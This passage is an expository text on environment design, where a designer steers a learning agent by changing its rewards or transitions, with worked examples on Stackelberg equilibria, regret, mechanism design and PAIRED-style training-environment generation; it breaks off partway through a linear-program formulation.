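# Choosing an environment's rewards and transitions to steer a learning agent

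## The designer's problem and the concepts it needs

Environment design is the study of how one party, the designer, can influence the behaviour of another, the agent, by changing the surroundings in which the agent acts. The agent has its own goals and may be a person, a company, a robot, or a program that learns by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error on numerical rewards. The designer cannot give the agent orders, but it can change the rewards for the agent's actions or what those actions lead to. Economists, game theorists and computer scientists work on versions of this problem, and they also call the designer a principal, leader, configurator, teacher or interested party, and the agent a follower, learner or opponent.

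### A shopkeeper and a customer

*Learning in Non-Cooperative Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Ramponi, Metelli and colleagues, 2021) starts with the example of a supermarket. The owner wants profit, while the customer wants to buy the essentials and leave quickly. The owner first chooses a shelf layout. The customer then takes whatever route suits them best, and the owner sees the route and the revenue and may try another layout.

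Real shops have a lot of money at stake here. Impulse purchases make up 30–50% or more of supermarket sales, according to *Modelling Customer Trajectories with Reinforcement Learning for Practical Retail Insights* (2026), and shopkeepers have long spread the bread and milk around the store to lengthen people's paths. But too many detours make shopping a nuisance and sales fall, so the most obstructive layout is usually not the best, and the owner has to work out how customers will react.

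### The agent's side: states, policies and values

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP:

$$M = (S, A, p, \mu, r, H)$$

Here $S$ is a set of states (where the customer stands, what is in the basket) and $A$ is a set of actions. The transition model $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The first state is drawn from the distribution $\mu$, and the agent earns reward $r(s)$ in state $s$. An episode, such as one shopping trip, lasts $H$ steps. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

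A policy is a rule for acting. It gives the probability of each action in each state at each step:

$$\pi_h(a \mid s)$$

The Q-value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and follows the policy afterwards:

$$Q_h^{\pi,p}(s,a) = r(s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h'=h+1}^{H} r(s_{h'}) \,\middle|\, s_h = s,\ a_h = a\right]$$

The value function averages the Q-value over the actions the policy might take:

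$$V_h^{\pi,p}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi_h(a \mid s)\, Q_h^{\pi,p}(s,a)$$

Averaging $V_1$ over the possible first states gives the expected return of the whole episode, written $V^{\pi,p}$.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a small example. A corridor has three cells, left, middle and right. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right-hand cell earns 1 and ends the episode. There is no fixed horizon, but a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much. From the middle cell, the value of heading right solves $V = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, which gives 0.976. From the left cell, the value is 0.857. Suppose a designer makes the floor slipperier, so that steps succeed only half the time. The two values drop to 0.909 and 0.744, but heading right is still best from both cells. The designer has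 made the agent worse off without changing its behaviour, which is an easy mistake to make in practice.

### Two reward functions and the order of moves

The designer has a reward function, $r_D$, separate from the agent's $r_A$. The two functions score the same sequence of states differently, so each combination of policy $\pi$ and transition model $p$ has two expected returns, $V_D^{\pi,p}$ and $V_A^{\pi,p}$. When the designer changes the transition model, it chooses a configuration $p$ from a set $P$. Ramponi and colleagues call this setting the non-cooperative configurable MDP. When the designer changes the reward, it adds an incentive to $r_A$ and leaves $p$ fixed, which is sometimes called "policy teaching".

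Either way the agent answers with a best response, a policy that is optimal for the agent in the environment it finds:

$$f(p) \in \arg\max_{\pi} V_A^{\pi,p}$$

The designer foresees this and chooses

$$p^* \in \arg\max_{p \in P} V_D^{f(p),\,p}$$

The pair $(p^*, f(p^*))$ is a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first. If $r_D$ and $r_A$ are the same function, the problem reduces to searching jointly for the best policy and environment. If they are exact opposites, the designer puts the agent in the worst environment available, and the agent responds with a policy robust to the worst case. Most of the interesting cases lie between these two.

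Moving first can help the leader a lot. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, the leader's first action gives it a reward of 2 if the follower replies with its own first action and 4 if the follower replies with its second. The leader's second action gives it 1 or 3 in the same two cases. The follower gets 1 for matching the leader's action and 0 otherwise. If both move at once, the leader plays its first action because it does better with that action whatever the follower does. The follower matches it, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead publicly commits to choosing by a fair coin flip, both replies give the follower the same expected reward. The leader then averages 3.5 if the follower chooses its second action, but only 1.5 if it chooses its first, which is less than the 2 the leader gets when both move at once.

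### Why ties matter

This definition leaves a gap because the agent may have several best responses, and policies that are equally good for the agent can give the designer very different outcomes. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour, while a weak one assumes that it breaks them against the designer.

One of Ramponi and colleagues' test environments shows how much this can matter. The agent starts at the middle of the left side of a 3×3 grid and wants to reach the exit, at the middle of the right side, in as few steps as possible. The designer earns 1 for every step the agent spends in the centre square and controls an obstacle there, which makes each attempt to go right from the centre fail with probability $q$. In a simplified version where all other moves succeed and there is no time limit, going straight takes one step to reach the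 centre and an average of $1/(1-q)$ attempts to leave it, while the shortest route that avoids the obstacle takes four steps.

| Obstacle strength $q$ | Steps going straight | Steps avoiding the obstacle | Designer's return, ties in its favour | Designer's return, ties against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

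In the last row, some four-step routes cross the centre once before turning aside. The designer should choose 2/3 when ties are favourable, but when they are unfavourable that choice earns nothing and 1/2 is best.

If the designer can set $q$ to any number, the problem nearly disappears. Setting $q$ to 0.66 earns 2.94 whichever way ties break, because there is no tie at 0.66. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, describe this as the usual defence of the strong version. For almost all payoffs, a leader free to randomise can get as close as it likes to the strong value by shifting its commitment slightly. But it may never reach that value. Any $q$ below 2/3 earns less than a slightly larger one, so no best setting exists when ties break against the designer. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) shows more generally that, in games with risk-sensitive players,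 an optimistic equilibrium always exists but a pessimistic one may not.

The defence also requires that the designer can adjust the environment continuously, which a shopkeeper with four possible layouts cannot do. Even when continuous adjustment is possible, a design just short of a tie is fragile, because a slightly careless agent may choose the other behaviour. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) measures this with a margin, which is the agent's payoff from the behaviour the designer wants minus its payoff from the best alternative. If the margin exceeds $\delta$, even an agent that accepts any payoff within $\delta$ of its optimum will do what the designer wants. In the grid, $q = 1/2$ earns the designer 2 with a margin of a whole step, and $q = 0.66$ earns 2.94 with a margin of about 0.06 of a step. Which is better depends on how precisely the agent optimises, which a designer often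 doesn't know.

Researchers handle ties in different ways. Ramponi and colleagues assume the strong version, though their results hold for any deterministic tie-breaking rule. Zhang, Chen and Parkes (2009), in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, assume the worst case, which is safer. *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) points out that this can be harder to compute, because the designer must solve a minimisation over best responses inside its own maximisation. Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, remove ties by giving the agent a bonus for randomness (entropy). The agent then has a unique best response, in which the probability of each action rises smoothly with its Q-value. When the bonus is small, the switch from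 one route to the other is still abrupt, so a careful designer would want a margin here too.

### Regret: the designer's and the agent's

A designer who does not know $r_A$ cannot compute $f(p)$ and has to try things out. Regret measures what the trying costs. Over $K$ episodes, with configuration $p_k$ in episode $k$, the designer's regret is

$$R_D(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( \max_{p \in P} V_D^{f(p),\,p} - V_D^{f(p_k),\,p_k} \right)$$

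Suppose three configurations are worth 6, 5 and 2 per episode to the designer. The designer uses the second 10 times, the third 4 times, and the first in every other episode. Using the first adds no regret, each use of the second adds 1, and each use of the third adds 4, so the total regret is 10 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 26.

The comparison inside the formula lets the agent respond anew to each alternative design. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, give an example in which holding the agent's response fixed misleads the designer. The designer chooses between two classifiers, such as spam filters, and senders adjust their messages to whichever one is in use. The first filter errs on 20% of messages adjusted to it, and the second on 25% of messages adjusted to it, so the first is better. But the second would have erred on only 5% of the messages written for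 the first, so a designer who holds the messages fixed will want to switch. After the switch, senders adapt and errors rise to 25%. The same faulty comparison now favors staying with the second filter, because the first would have erred on 90% of the new messages. In this example, keeping regret low under either comparison forces regret under the other to grow in proportion to time.

The agent's regret is a separate quantity. It is the agent's shortfall, on its own reward, against the best single policy it could have used throughout:

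$$R_A(K) = \max_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{K} V_A^{\pi,\,p_k} - \sum_{k=1}^{K} V_A^{\pi_k,\,p_k}$$

An agent is "no-regret" if this shortfall, divided by $K$, tends to zero. The designer can still do badly against such an agent. In the example with 6, 5 and 2, the agent gave its best response every time, so its regret was zero or less, but the designer lost 26. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that if the designer knows only that the agent is no-regret, and not the agent's payoffs, then for any method the designer uses there is some no-regret agent and some game in which the designer's regret grows linearly.

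### How fast regret grows

Theorems about designers mostly concern how fast regret grows with the number of episodes. The table gives illustrative totals for the four common rates.

| Growth of regret | 100 episodes | 10,000 episodes | 1,000,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ($0.1K$) | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Square-root ($\sqrt{K}$) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Logarithmic ($\ln K$) | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
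| Bounded (at most 26) | 26 | 26 | 26 |

If regret is linear, the designer loses as much per episode at the end as at the start. Under the other three rates, the average loss per episode tends to zero.

Square-root growth is typical of worst-case guarantees. The classic setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses among $m$ options with unknown average payoffs. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) explains why no method can do better over $n$ rounds. If one option is better than the rest by only about $\sqrt{m/n}$, the difference is too small to detect in the time available, and the player loses about $n\sqrt{m/n} = \sqrt{mn}$.

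The player's total loss grows logarithmically with the number of rounds $K$ when the gaps between options stay fixed. Telling apart two options with gap $\Delta$ takes about $\ln K / \Delta^2$ trials, and each trial of the worse option loses $\Delta$ on average, for a total of about $\ln K / \Delta$. The total keeps rising because the player must keep rechecking the options that look worse.

Bounded regret means that the designer's total loss never passes some fixed number, and achieving it requires extra knowledge. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, achieve it for a player who knows the best option's value and a lower bound on the gap, and prove that knowing the gap alone is not enough. A designer can also learn from what the agent does, in addition to its own payoff. But bounded regret is not necessarily better over the length of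 a real project. In the table, logarithmic regret would take about 200 billion episodes to reach 26, so the constants deserve as much attention as the rate.

### Sample complexity

Sample complexity is the number of episodes a designer needs to find a design within $\varepsilon$ of the best, usually with probability at least $1-\delta$. It doesn't count the designer's losses during the search. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the benchmark of about $|S||A|H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, for an agent learning its own policy in an unknown MDP. Halving the permitted error therefore roughly quadruples the number of episodes.

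A regret bound often yields a sample-complexity bound. If regret after $K$ episodes is at most $C\sqrt{K}$, a design picked at random from those already used falls short of the best design by at most $C/\sqrt{K}$ on average. By the conversion in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), about $(C/\varepsilon)^2$ episodes are enough to bring this average shortfall down to $\varepsilon$. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 episodes.

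Going the other way is less reliable. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) uses a related measure, the number of episodes whose shortfall exceeds $\varepsilon$. In the example with 6, 5 and 2, that number is 14 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 but only 4 if $\varepsilon$ is 1, because the second configuration then counts as good enough. A method can satisfy a bound on this number and still lose $\varepsilon/2$ in every episode forever, so its regret grows linearly.

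### Four questions for a designer

The designer first needs to establish what they can change. Zhang, Chen and Parkes describe a website whose operator may add, remove and move modules but must stay within a template and keep the main components. Limits like these determine whether the designer can induce the behaviour they want, and whether they can make it strictly better for the agent than any alternative, rather than tied with one.

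The design problem also depends on what the designer knows about the agent. If the designer knows $r_A$ and how the agent makes decisions, it can calculate the best design before the agent acts. Otherwise, each design it tries also provides evidence about the agent's preferences.

The designer's problem also depends on how the agent adapts. Zhang, Chen and Parkes mostly assume that the agent responds to the current environment without considering later changes. But a customer who suspects that the owner will move the milk to wherever customers linger might hurry past on purpose. An agent that is still learning may also take a long time to reach a best response, so its early behavior can mislead the designer about $r_A$.

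Finally, the designer has to define success. An owner who experiments while the shop is open should care about regret, while one who uses a trial store to choose a layout for a hundred branches should care more about sample complexity. The designer also has to decide whether to count the cost of the changes themselves, which would matter to a shopkeeper who moves every shelf each night. Ramponi and colleagues leave this cost out, though they acknowledge that reconfiguring an environment typically costs more than learning a policy.

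## Telling environment design from mechanism design and from training-environment generation

A designer with the shopkeeper's problem can draw on work on several related problems, some of which go by the same name. The methods don't transfer automatically, because researchers in these fields make different assumptions about what the agent reveals and use "regret" for different quantities.

### The 2009 framework

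Zhang and colleagues break environment design into six components, illustrated here with the website from the first section, whose owner wants visitors to contribute content.

| Component | Symbol | On the website |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | $e$ | The site as it stands |
| Agent model | $\theta$, $f$ | The visitor's tastes and free time ($\theta$), and the rule that turns them into decisions ($f$) |
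| Environment change | $\Delta$ | Adding, removing or moving modules |
| Admissibility condition | – | Stay within the template and keep the main components |
| Transition function | $F$ | How a change alters the page |
| Goal function | $G$ | The value of the visitor staying and contributing |

The designer picks a change $\Delta$, which turns the environment $e$ into $e' = F(e, \Delta)$. The agent then chooses a decision $x$ from the set $f(\theta, e')$, and the designer receives $G(x, \Delta)$. The designer knows $f$ but usually not $\theta$. Because $G$ depends on $\Delta$, it can include a penalty for the change.

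The admissibility condition expresses the idea that the designer can make only "limited changes". Doing nothing is always admissible. Beyond that, the limits can depend on how the agent responds. In one version of the problem, the agent minimises the total cost of its activities and the designer changes the cost of activity $j$ by $\Delta_j$, subject to

$$D^L_j \le \Delta_j \le D^U_j, \qquad D_{\min} \le \sum_j \Delta_j x_j \le D_{\max}$$

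where $x_j$ is how much of activity $j$ the agent then does. Suppose the website may pay up to £2 per upload and £1 per comment, and at most £10 a week in total. Paying both maximum rates is admissible if the visitor responds with three uploads and four comments, which cost £10. It isn't if the visitor makes four uploads and three comments, which cost £11. So the designer has to predict the response even to know whether a change is allowed.

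### Mechanism design: asking instead of watching

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with writing rules for people who hold private information, as in an auction or a vote. The agents send reports, and the rules map the reports to outcomes. In an auction, bidder $i$ has a private valuation $v_i$ and everyone submits bids $b$. An allocation rule $g$ decides who gets what, and a payment rule $p$ decides what they pay, so the bidder's utility is $v_i(g_i(b)) - p_i(b)$. The auction is incentive compatible in dominant strategies if honesty is at least as good as any other report, whatever the other bidders do:

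$$u_i(v_i, (v_i, b_{-i})) \ge u_i(v_i, (b_i, b_{-i}))$$

The second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, has this property. Suppose a bidder values a painting at 7. If the best rival bid is 5, an honest bid wins and gains 2, and no other winning bid would lower the price. If the best rival bid is 9, the bidder can win only by paying 9 and losing 2. As Garrido-Merchán explains, the bid affects whether the bidder wins but not what the bidder pays. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism extends this to several items by charging each bidder the value that the others lose because that bidder takes part. Each bidder's net gain then equals their contribution to the group. Researchers who train teams of cooperating agents use the same formula as a reward, but their purpose is to reduce the noise in each agent's learning signal.

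Because of the revelation principle, mechanism designers can often consider only mechanisms in which participants are honest. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (2025) gives a version for auctions, in which an adapted auction with honest bidding can produce the same outcome as any equilibrium with dishonest bidding.

A first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid, shows how this works. Suppose two bidders have values that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each does best to bid half their value if the other does too. A bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.4, wins with probability 0.8, and gains 0.32 on average. If the auctioneer instead asks each bidder for their value and bids half of it for them, reporting 0.8 still gains 0.32, while reporting 0.6 amounts to bidding 0.3 and gains only 0.30. Honesty is now an equilibrium,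 but this is a weaker property than the inequality above because honesty is only guaranteed to be best if the other bidder is honest too.

This saves the designer a lot of work, because the agents are known to tell the truth as long as the design satisfies certain constraints, and the designer only has to optimise subject to those. An environment designer, by contrast, has to work out the agent's best response to every design. Mechanism designers sometimes face the same difficulty. In *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design*, Ho, Niu and colleagues (2026) note that the revelation principle fails in many settings, for example when a bidder's private type limits which actions they can take. Sellers may also prefer a simple format, as when Google moved its advertising sales to first-price auctions in 2019, citing transparency. Ho and colleagues therefore treat the auctioneer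 as a Stackelberg leader with several followers, which is much closer to the shopkeeper's problem.

### What behaviour reveals

In mechanism design the centre gathers private information and then makes the decision. In environment design, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the agents act for themselves and the designer infers their preferences from what they do. A single observation usually gives the designer less information than an honest report. If a customer buys at £5 and refuses at £8, the designer learns only that their value is between the two, whereas a bidder with good reason to be honest would report the exact figure, such as £7. A designer who sees decision $x$ in environment $e$ learns only that $\theta$ is among the parameters for which $x$ is a best decision there. The designer can never distinguish two customers who would behave identically under every admissible change, but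 it doesn't need to if its goal depends only on behaviour and the change made.

Repeated observation makes up for some of this. When there is a finite set $I$ of possible parameters, Zhang and colleagues give a procedure that comes within $\kappa$ of the best achievable goal value in at most

$$\left\lceil \log_2 \left\lceil \frac{G_u - G_l}{\kappa} \right\rceil \right\rceil + |I|$$

rounds, where $G_u$ and $G_l$ are upper and lower bounds on the goal. Each round either changes the value the designer aims for or rules out at least one candidate. With 50 candidates, goal values between 0 and 16, and $\kappa = 1$, the bound is 54 rounds. But the bound assumes an agent that doesn't look ahead. One that does, like the customer who hurries past on purpose, can mislead the designer much as a bidder can lie, and nothing in the procedure gives it a reason not to.

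### Mechanisms that designers learn by reinforcement learning

Some auctions also rely on observed behaviour. In an iterative auction, the auctioneer posts prices, sees who wants to buy, and adjusts the prices. This can be slow. Canada's 2014 radio spectrum auction lasted 108 rounds. In *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero (2026) trained a neural network to choose the prices and penalised it by 1 for every round.

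Their smallest experiment has one item and two bidders, whose values are (2, 1), (4, 3) or (6, 5) with probabilities 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40. A price clears the market if it lies between the two values. The baseline Bayesian rule looks only one step ahead, so it starts at 5, the price most likely to clear immediately. If that fails, the auctioneer can't tell which of the other two cases holds, because neither bidder would buy at 5 in either case. The rule then tries 3 and finally 1, for an average of 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.85 rounds. All five trained networks instead started at about 3.5. That price clears with probability 0.35, and if it fails, the number of buyers identifies the right price, since no buyers means the values are low and two buyers means they are high. The networks therefore average 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 2 = 1.65 rounds.

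The gap can be much larger. Paul Tosta and colleagues construct auctions with $K$ possible pairs of values in which the greedy approach averages $(K+2)/3$ rounds, while an informative one needs at most $\lceil \log_2(K+1) \rceil$. For $K = 100$, that is an average of 34 rounds against at most 7. On a standard benchmark with many items, the network's main benefit was speed. It used roughly 300–900 times less computation than the Bayesian method to choose prices, not counting training, but needed more rounds on average in three of the four domains. For now, the evidence that learned prices gather information better comes from the small example.

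*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned mechanism on people. Four players share a pool of 200 units. Each round, a planner allocates units from the pool, and each player decides how many to return and keeps the rest. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200. Equal allocation invites free riding, and only 5% of those games reached round 40 with all four players still active. Allocation in proportion to past returns kept 60% of games going, but never with all four players, because anyone who returned nothing received nothing from then on.

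The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained a planner on these imitations and tested it with new people. Players' total earnings were about 150% higher than under proportional allocation. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone earns the same, was just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4. The planner typically cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer.

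Koster and colleagues then wrote a simpler rule that mixes equal and proportional allocation, giving equal allocation a weight of $(R/200)^{22}$ when the pool holds $R$ units. The weight is about 10% at 180 units and 57% at 195. This rule earned about as much as the original planner, with less inequality, and players preferred it. A retrained planner later earned more than the simple rule, again with more inequality. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) found a similar pattern among simulated agents on a network, where equal allocation drove cooperation to nearly 0 and a learned planner raised it to nearly 1.

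Koster's planner is closer to environment design with several agents by the 2009 definitions, although researchers call this work mechanism design. The planner observes what players do and changes what they receive, without requiring them to report anything.

In learned auctions that do use bidders' reports, "regret" means the most a bidder could gain by lying. Designers train the auction to keep regret small, because it is difficult to guarantee that bidders can't gain by lying to a neural network. Measuring regret requires finding the most profitable lie. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual searches often miss it, so a low reported regret may mean only that the search was weak. With three bidders and ten items, the estimated regret of an auction network named RegretFormer rose from 0.005 under its own search settings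 to 0.144 under another network's.

### Hidden actions and changed beliefs

Contract design deals with a principal who sees results but not the actions behind them. Suppose a salesperson's effort raises the chance of a sale from 40% to 80% and costs them the equivalent of £10. An owner who could see the effort would pay £10 for it. If the owner sees only sales and can't fine the salesperson for failing, the bonus must be £25 per sale, because a 40-percentage-point higher chance of earning it has to be worth £10. The expected payment is then £20. Zhang and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by assuming the designer can observe the agent's decisions.

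In information design, the designer changes what the agent believes. Suppose 30% of a shop's products suit a particular customer. The customer can't tell which ones, and buys a product only if it is at least 50% likely to be suitable. Without information the customer buys nothing, and with full information they buy the suitable 30%. If the shop recommends every suitable product and three-sevenths of the others, it recommends 60% of its products. Half of the recommended products are suitable, so the customer buys them all. This works only if the customer knows the shop's rule and trusts the shop to follow it.

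The two kinds of private information can occur together. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) studies agents who first report a private type and then choose an action. The designer must make honest reporting worthwhile even for an agent who could lie and then choose the action that best exploits the lie.

### Generating environments to train an agent

Machine-learning researchers use "unsupervised environment design" for a different task, which is generating practice environments automatically. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced it and cited the 2009 framework as related work. But the designer in this paper is a developer who owns the agent and sets its reward. The developer wants the agent to cope with situations that nobody foresaw, and has no particular use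 for its behaviour in the practice environments.

The developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and each setting of the parameters gives one level. Random levels rarely contain interesting structure. A generator that earns reward whenever the agent fails has an easy solution, which is to wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, avoids both problems by training three players together: the agent the developer cares about (the protagonist), a second agent (the antagonist), and a level generator. Each round goes as follows:

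1. The generator builds a level by placing the start, the goal and the walls one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The generator and the antagonist receive this regret as their reward, the protagonist receives its negative, and all three update their policies.

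Some illustrative returns show why the generator maximises regret.

| Level | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Walled-off goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short maze that only the antagonist solves | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long maze that only the antagonist solves | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The generator gets no reward for trivial or impossible levels. If faster solutions receive more reward, as they do here, the generator's reward is highest for the easiest level that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns to solve that level, the generator has to find a harder one.

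On human-designed mazes that none of the agents had seen, PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder one in 18%. Agents trained against a purely hostile generator solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random levels solved neither.

### What minimax regret guarantees, and when it fails

For a policy $\pi$ on a level $\ell$, the exact regret is

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \ell) = U(\pi^*_\ell, \ell) - U(\pi, \ell)$$

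where $U$ is the expected return and $\pi^*_\ell$ is the best policy for that level. A minimax-regret policy makes the largest regret over all levels as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED's protagonist has such a policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the antagonist and generator are also making their best joint choice.

They also prove that a minimax-regret policy succeeds on every solvable level if some policy can do so and if the gap between rewards for success and failure is larger than the variation within either category. Suppose that, on five levels, one policy always scores 75, which counts as success, while five specialists each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth. The specialists have the higher average score, 80 to 75. But the first policy's worst regret is 25 and each specialist's is 100, so minimax regret favours the first policy.

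The first condition fails if the agent can't tell apart two levels that call for different actions. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical, with the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. The best it can do is guess, which gives an average reward of 0 and a regret of 1 on each maze. In ordinary mazes, the agent earns 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so its regret can't exceed 0.9. A regret-maximising generator therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, even though the agent has nothing left to learn from them, and the agent may never learn the ordinary ones. Under the first section's definition of the agent's regret, which compares the agent with the best single policy, guessing has an expected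 regret of about zero over a long, even mix of the two T-mazes.

Beukman and colleagues fix this by holding the agent's behaviour constant in situations it can encounter on the T-mazes, then repeating the game on the remaining levels. Each repetition maintains or improves the worst-case regret on the levels not yet used. However, repeating the game until the generator has covered every level is impractical in large environments.

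Developers also usually can't compute exact regret, since that requires the best policy for each level. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026), learned generators like PAIRED's tend to do worse than methods that create random levels and replay the high-scoring ones. The usual scores are also flawed: one rewards levels where the agent does better than expected, and another can't be used to identify a hard level until the agent has made at least one good attempt at it. Some researchers now score levels by "learnability", $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time, and zero when it always or never succeeds. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this score, and *Beyond Fixed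 Tasks* (2025) extends the approach to generating tasks together with levels.

Mead and colleagues return to learned generators, but theirs builds a level as the agent explores, and only the parts the agent sees. The generator therefore gets feedback throughout the level instead of only at the end. They also score levels by how far the agent's prospects fall from the best point it reached. In mazes where the agent must fetch a key, their method beat the replay methods, and by a wider margin when the training levels grew from 13×13 to 17×17 and 21×21. Learnability did poorly in these mazes. But their method took about four times as long to train, so replay remains a sensible choice for small environments. The mazes are also still very small compared with most real tasks.

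### Removing side effects without changing behaviour

Sometimes a designer is happy with the agent's behavior and objects only to its side effects. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) gives the example of a robot that pushes a box across a room and dirties a rug on the way. The robot's model of its task doesn't include the rug. The owner could retrain the robot, but laying a protective sheet over the rug is simpler.

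In their method, the robot shows the designer sample runs of its policy. The designer picks the change with the largest reduction in harm after subtracting the change's cost, and the robot plans again. This continues until the harm is within the designer's tolerance or no worthwhile change remains. The designer undoes any change that would reduce the robot's performance by more than a set amount. A change is certain to leave the policy unchanged if it affects only features the policy doesn't depend on and the robot always breaks ties the same way.

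In their simulation, dirtying the rug costs 5, covering it with a sheet costs 0.2 per unit of area, and removing it costs 0.4 per unit. For a six-unit rug, the sheet has a net benefit of 3.8 and removal has a net benefit of 2.6. In their driving example, preserving the policy costs more than changing it. Filling a pothole costs 2 and leaves the car's policy unchanged, while lowering the speed limit costs 0.5 per pothole but makes the car drive differently.

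The approach seems practical for minor harms. In the box-pushing simulation, the designer needed only five sample runs to find a policy-preserving change that avoided the damage. In a survey with 180 valid responses, 74% said they would lay such a sheet. But the guarantee depends on what the robot's model includes. A robot that considers floor coverings might change its route when it detects the sheet, and the designer would again have to predict its best response.

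### The problems side by side

| Problem | Designer's lever | Designer's information | Agent's behaviour | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment design | Rewards or transitions, within limits | Known preferences, or inferences from behaviour | Best response to the current environment | Designer's return; "regret" is the shortfall against the best design |
| Mechanism design | Rules that map reports to outcomes and payments | Agents' reports | Reports in its own interest, which means honestly if the rules are incentive compatible | Revenue or welfare; "regret" is the most an agent could gain by lying |
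| Contract design | Payments that depend on results | Results, but not actions | Chooses hidden effort in its own interest | Designer's return after payments |
| Information design | What the agent learns about the world | Facts the agent lacks | Updates its beliefs, then acts in its own interest | Designer's return |
| Training-environment generation | Practice levels | The agent's returns during training | Learns by trial and error | Performance on new levels; "regret" is the shortfall against the best policy for each level |
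| Environment shaping | Features that cause side effects | Sample runs of the agent's policy | Keeps its policy, or performs within a set slack | Reduction in harm minus the cost of the change |

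## Setting rewards for an agent whose preferences are known

When the designer knows the agent's rewards and the transition model, finding a good incentive is purely a computational problem. It is easy if the designer has already decided exactly what the agent should do, and much harder if the designer also has to choose that behavior.

### The cheapest incentive for a fixed target

Suppose the designer wants the agent to follow a target policy $\pi_T$ and can add a bonus $\Delta(s)$ to the agent's reward in each state. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, find the cheapest bonuses with a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Standard software solves such problems quickly. The program minimises $V_\Delta(s_0)$, the expected payout from the start state $s_0$. With $\gamma$ as the weight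 on a reward one step later, and writing $p_T(s' \mid s)$ for the transition probabilities under the target policy, the constraints are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&(1)\quad V_A(s) = r_A(s) + \Delta(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_T(s' \mid s)\, V_A(s') \\
&(2)\quad \sum_{s'} p_T(s' \mid s)\, V_A(s') - \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_A(s') \ge \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \ne \pi_T(s) \\
&(3)\quad V_\Delta(s) = \Delta(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_T(s' \mid s)\, V_\Delta(s') \\
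&(4)\quad V_\Delta(s_0) \le D_{\max} \\
&(5)\quad \Delta(s) \ge 0
\end{aligned}
$$

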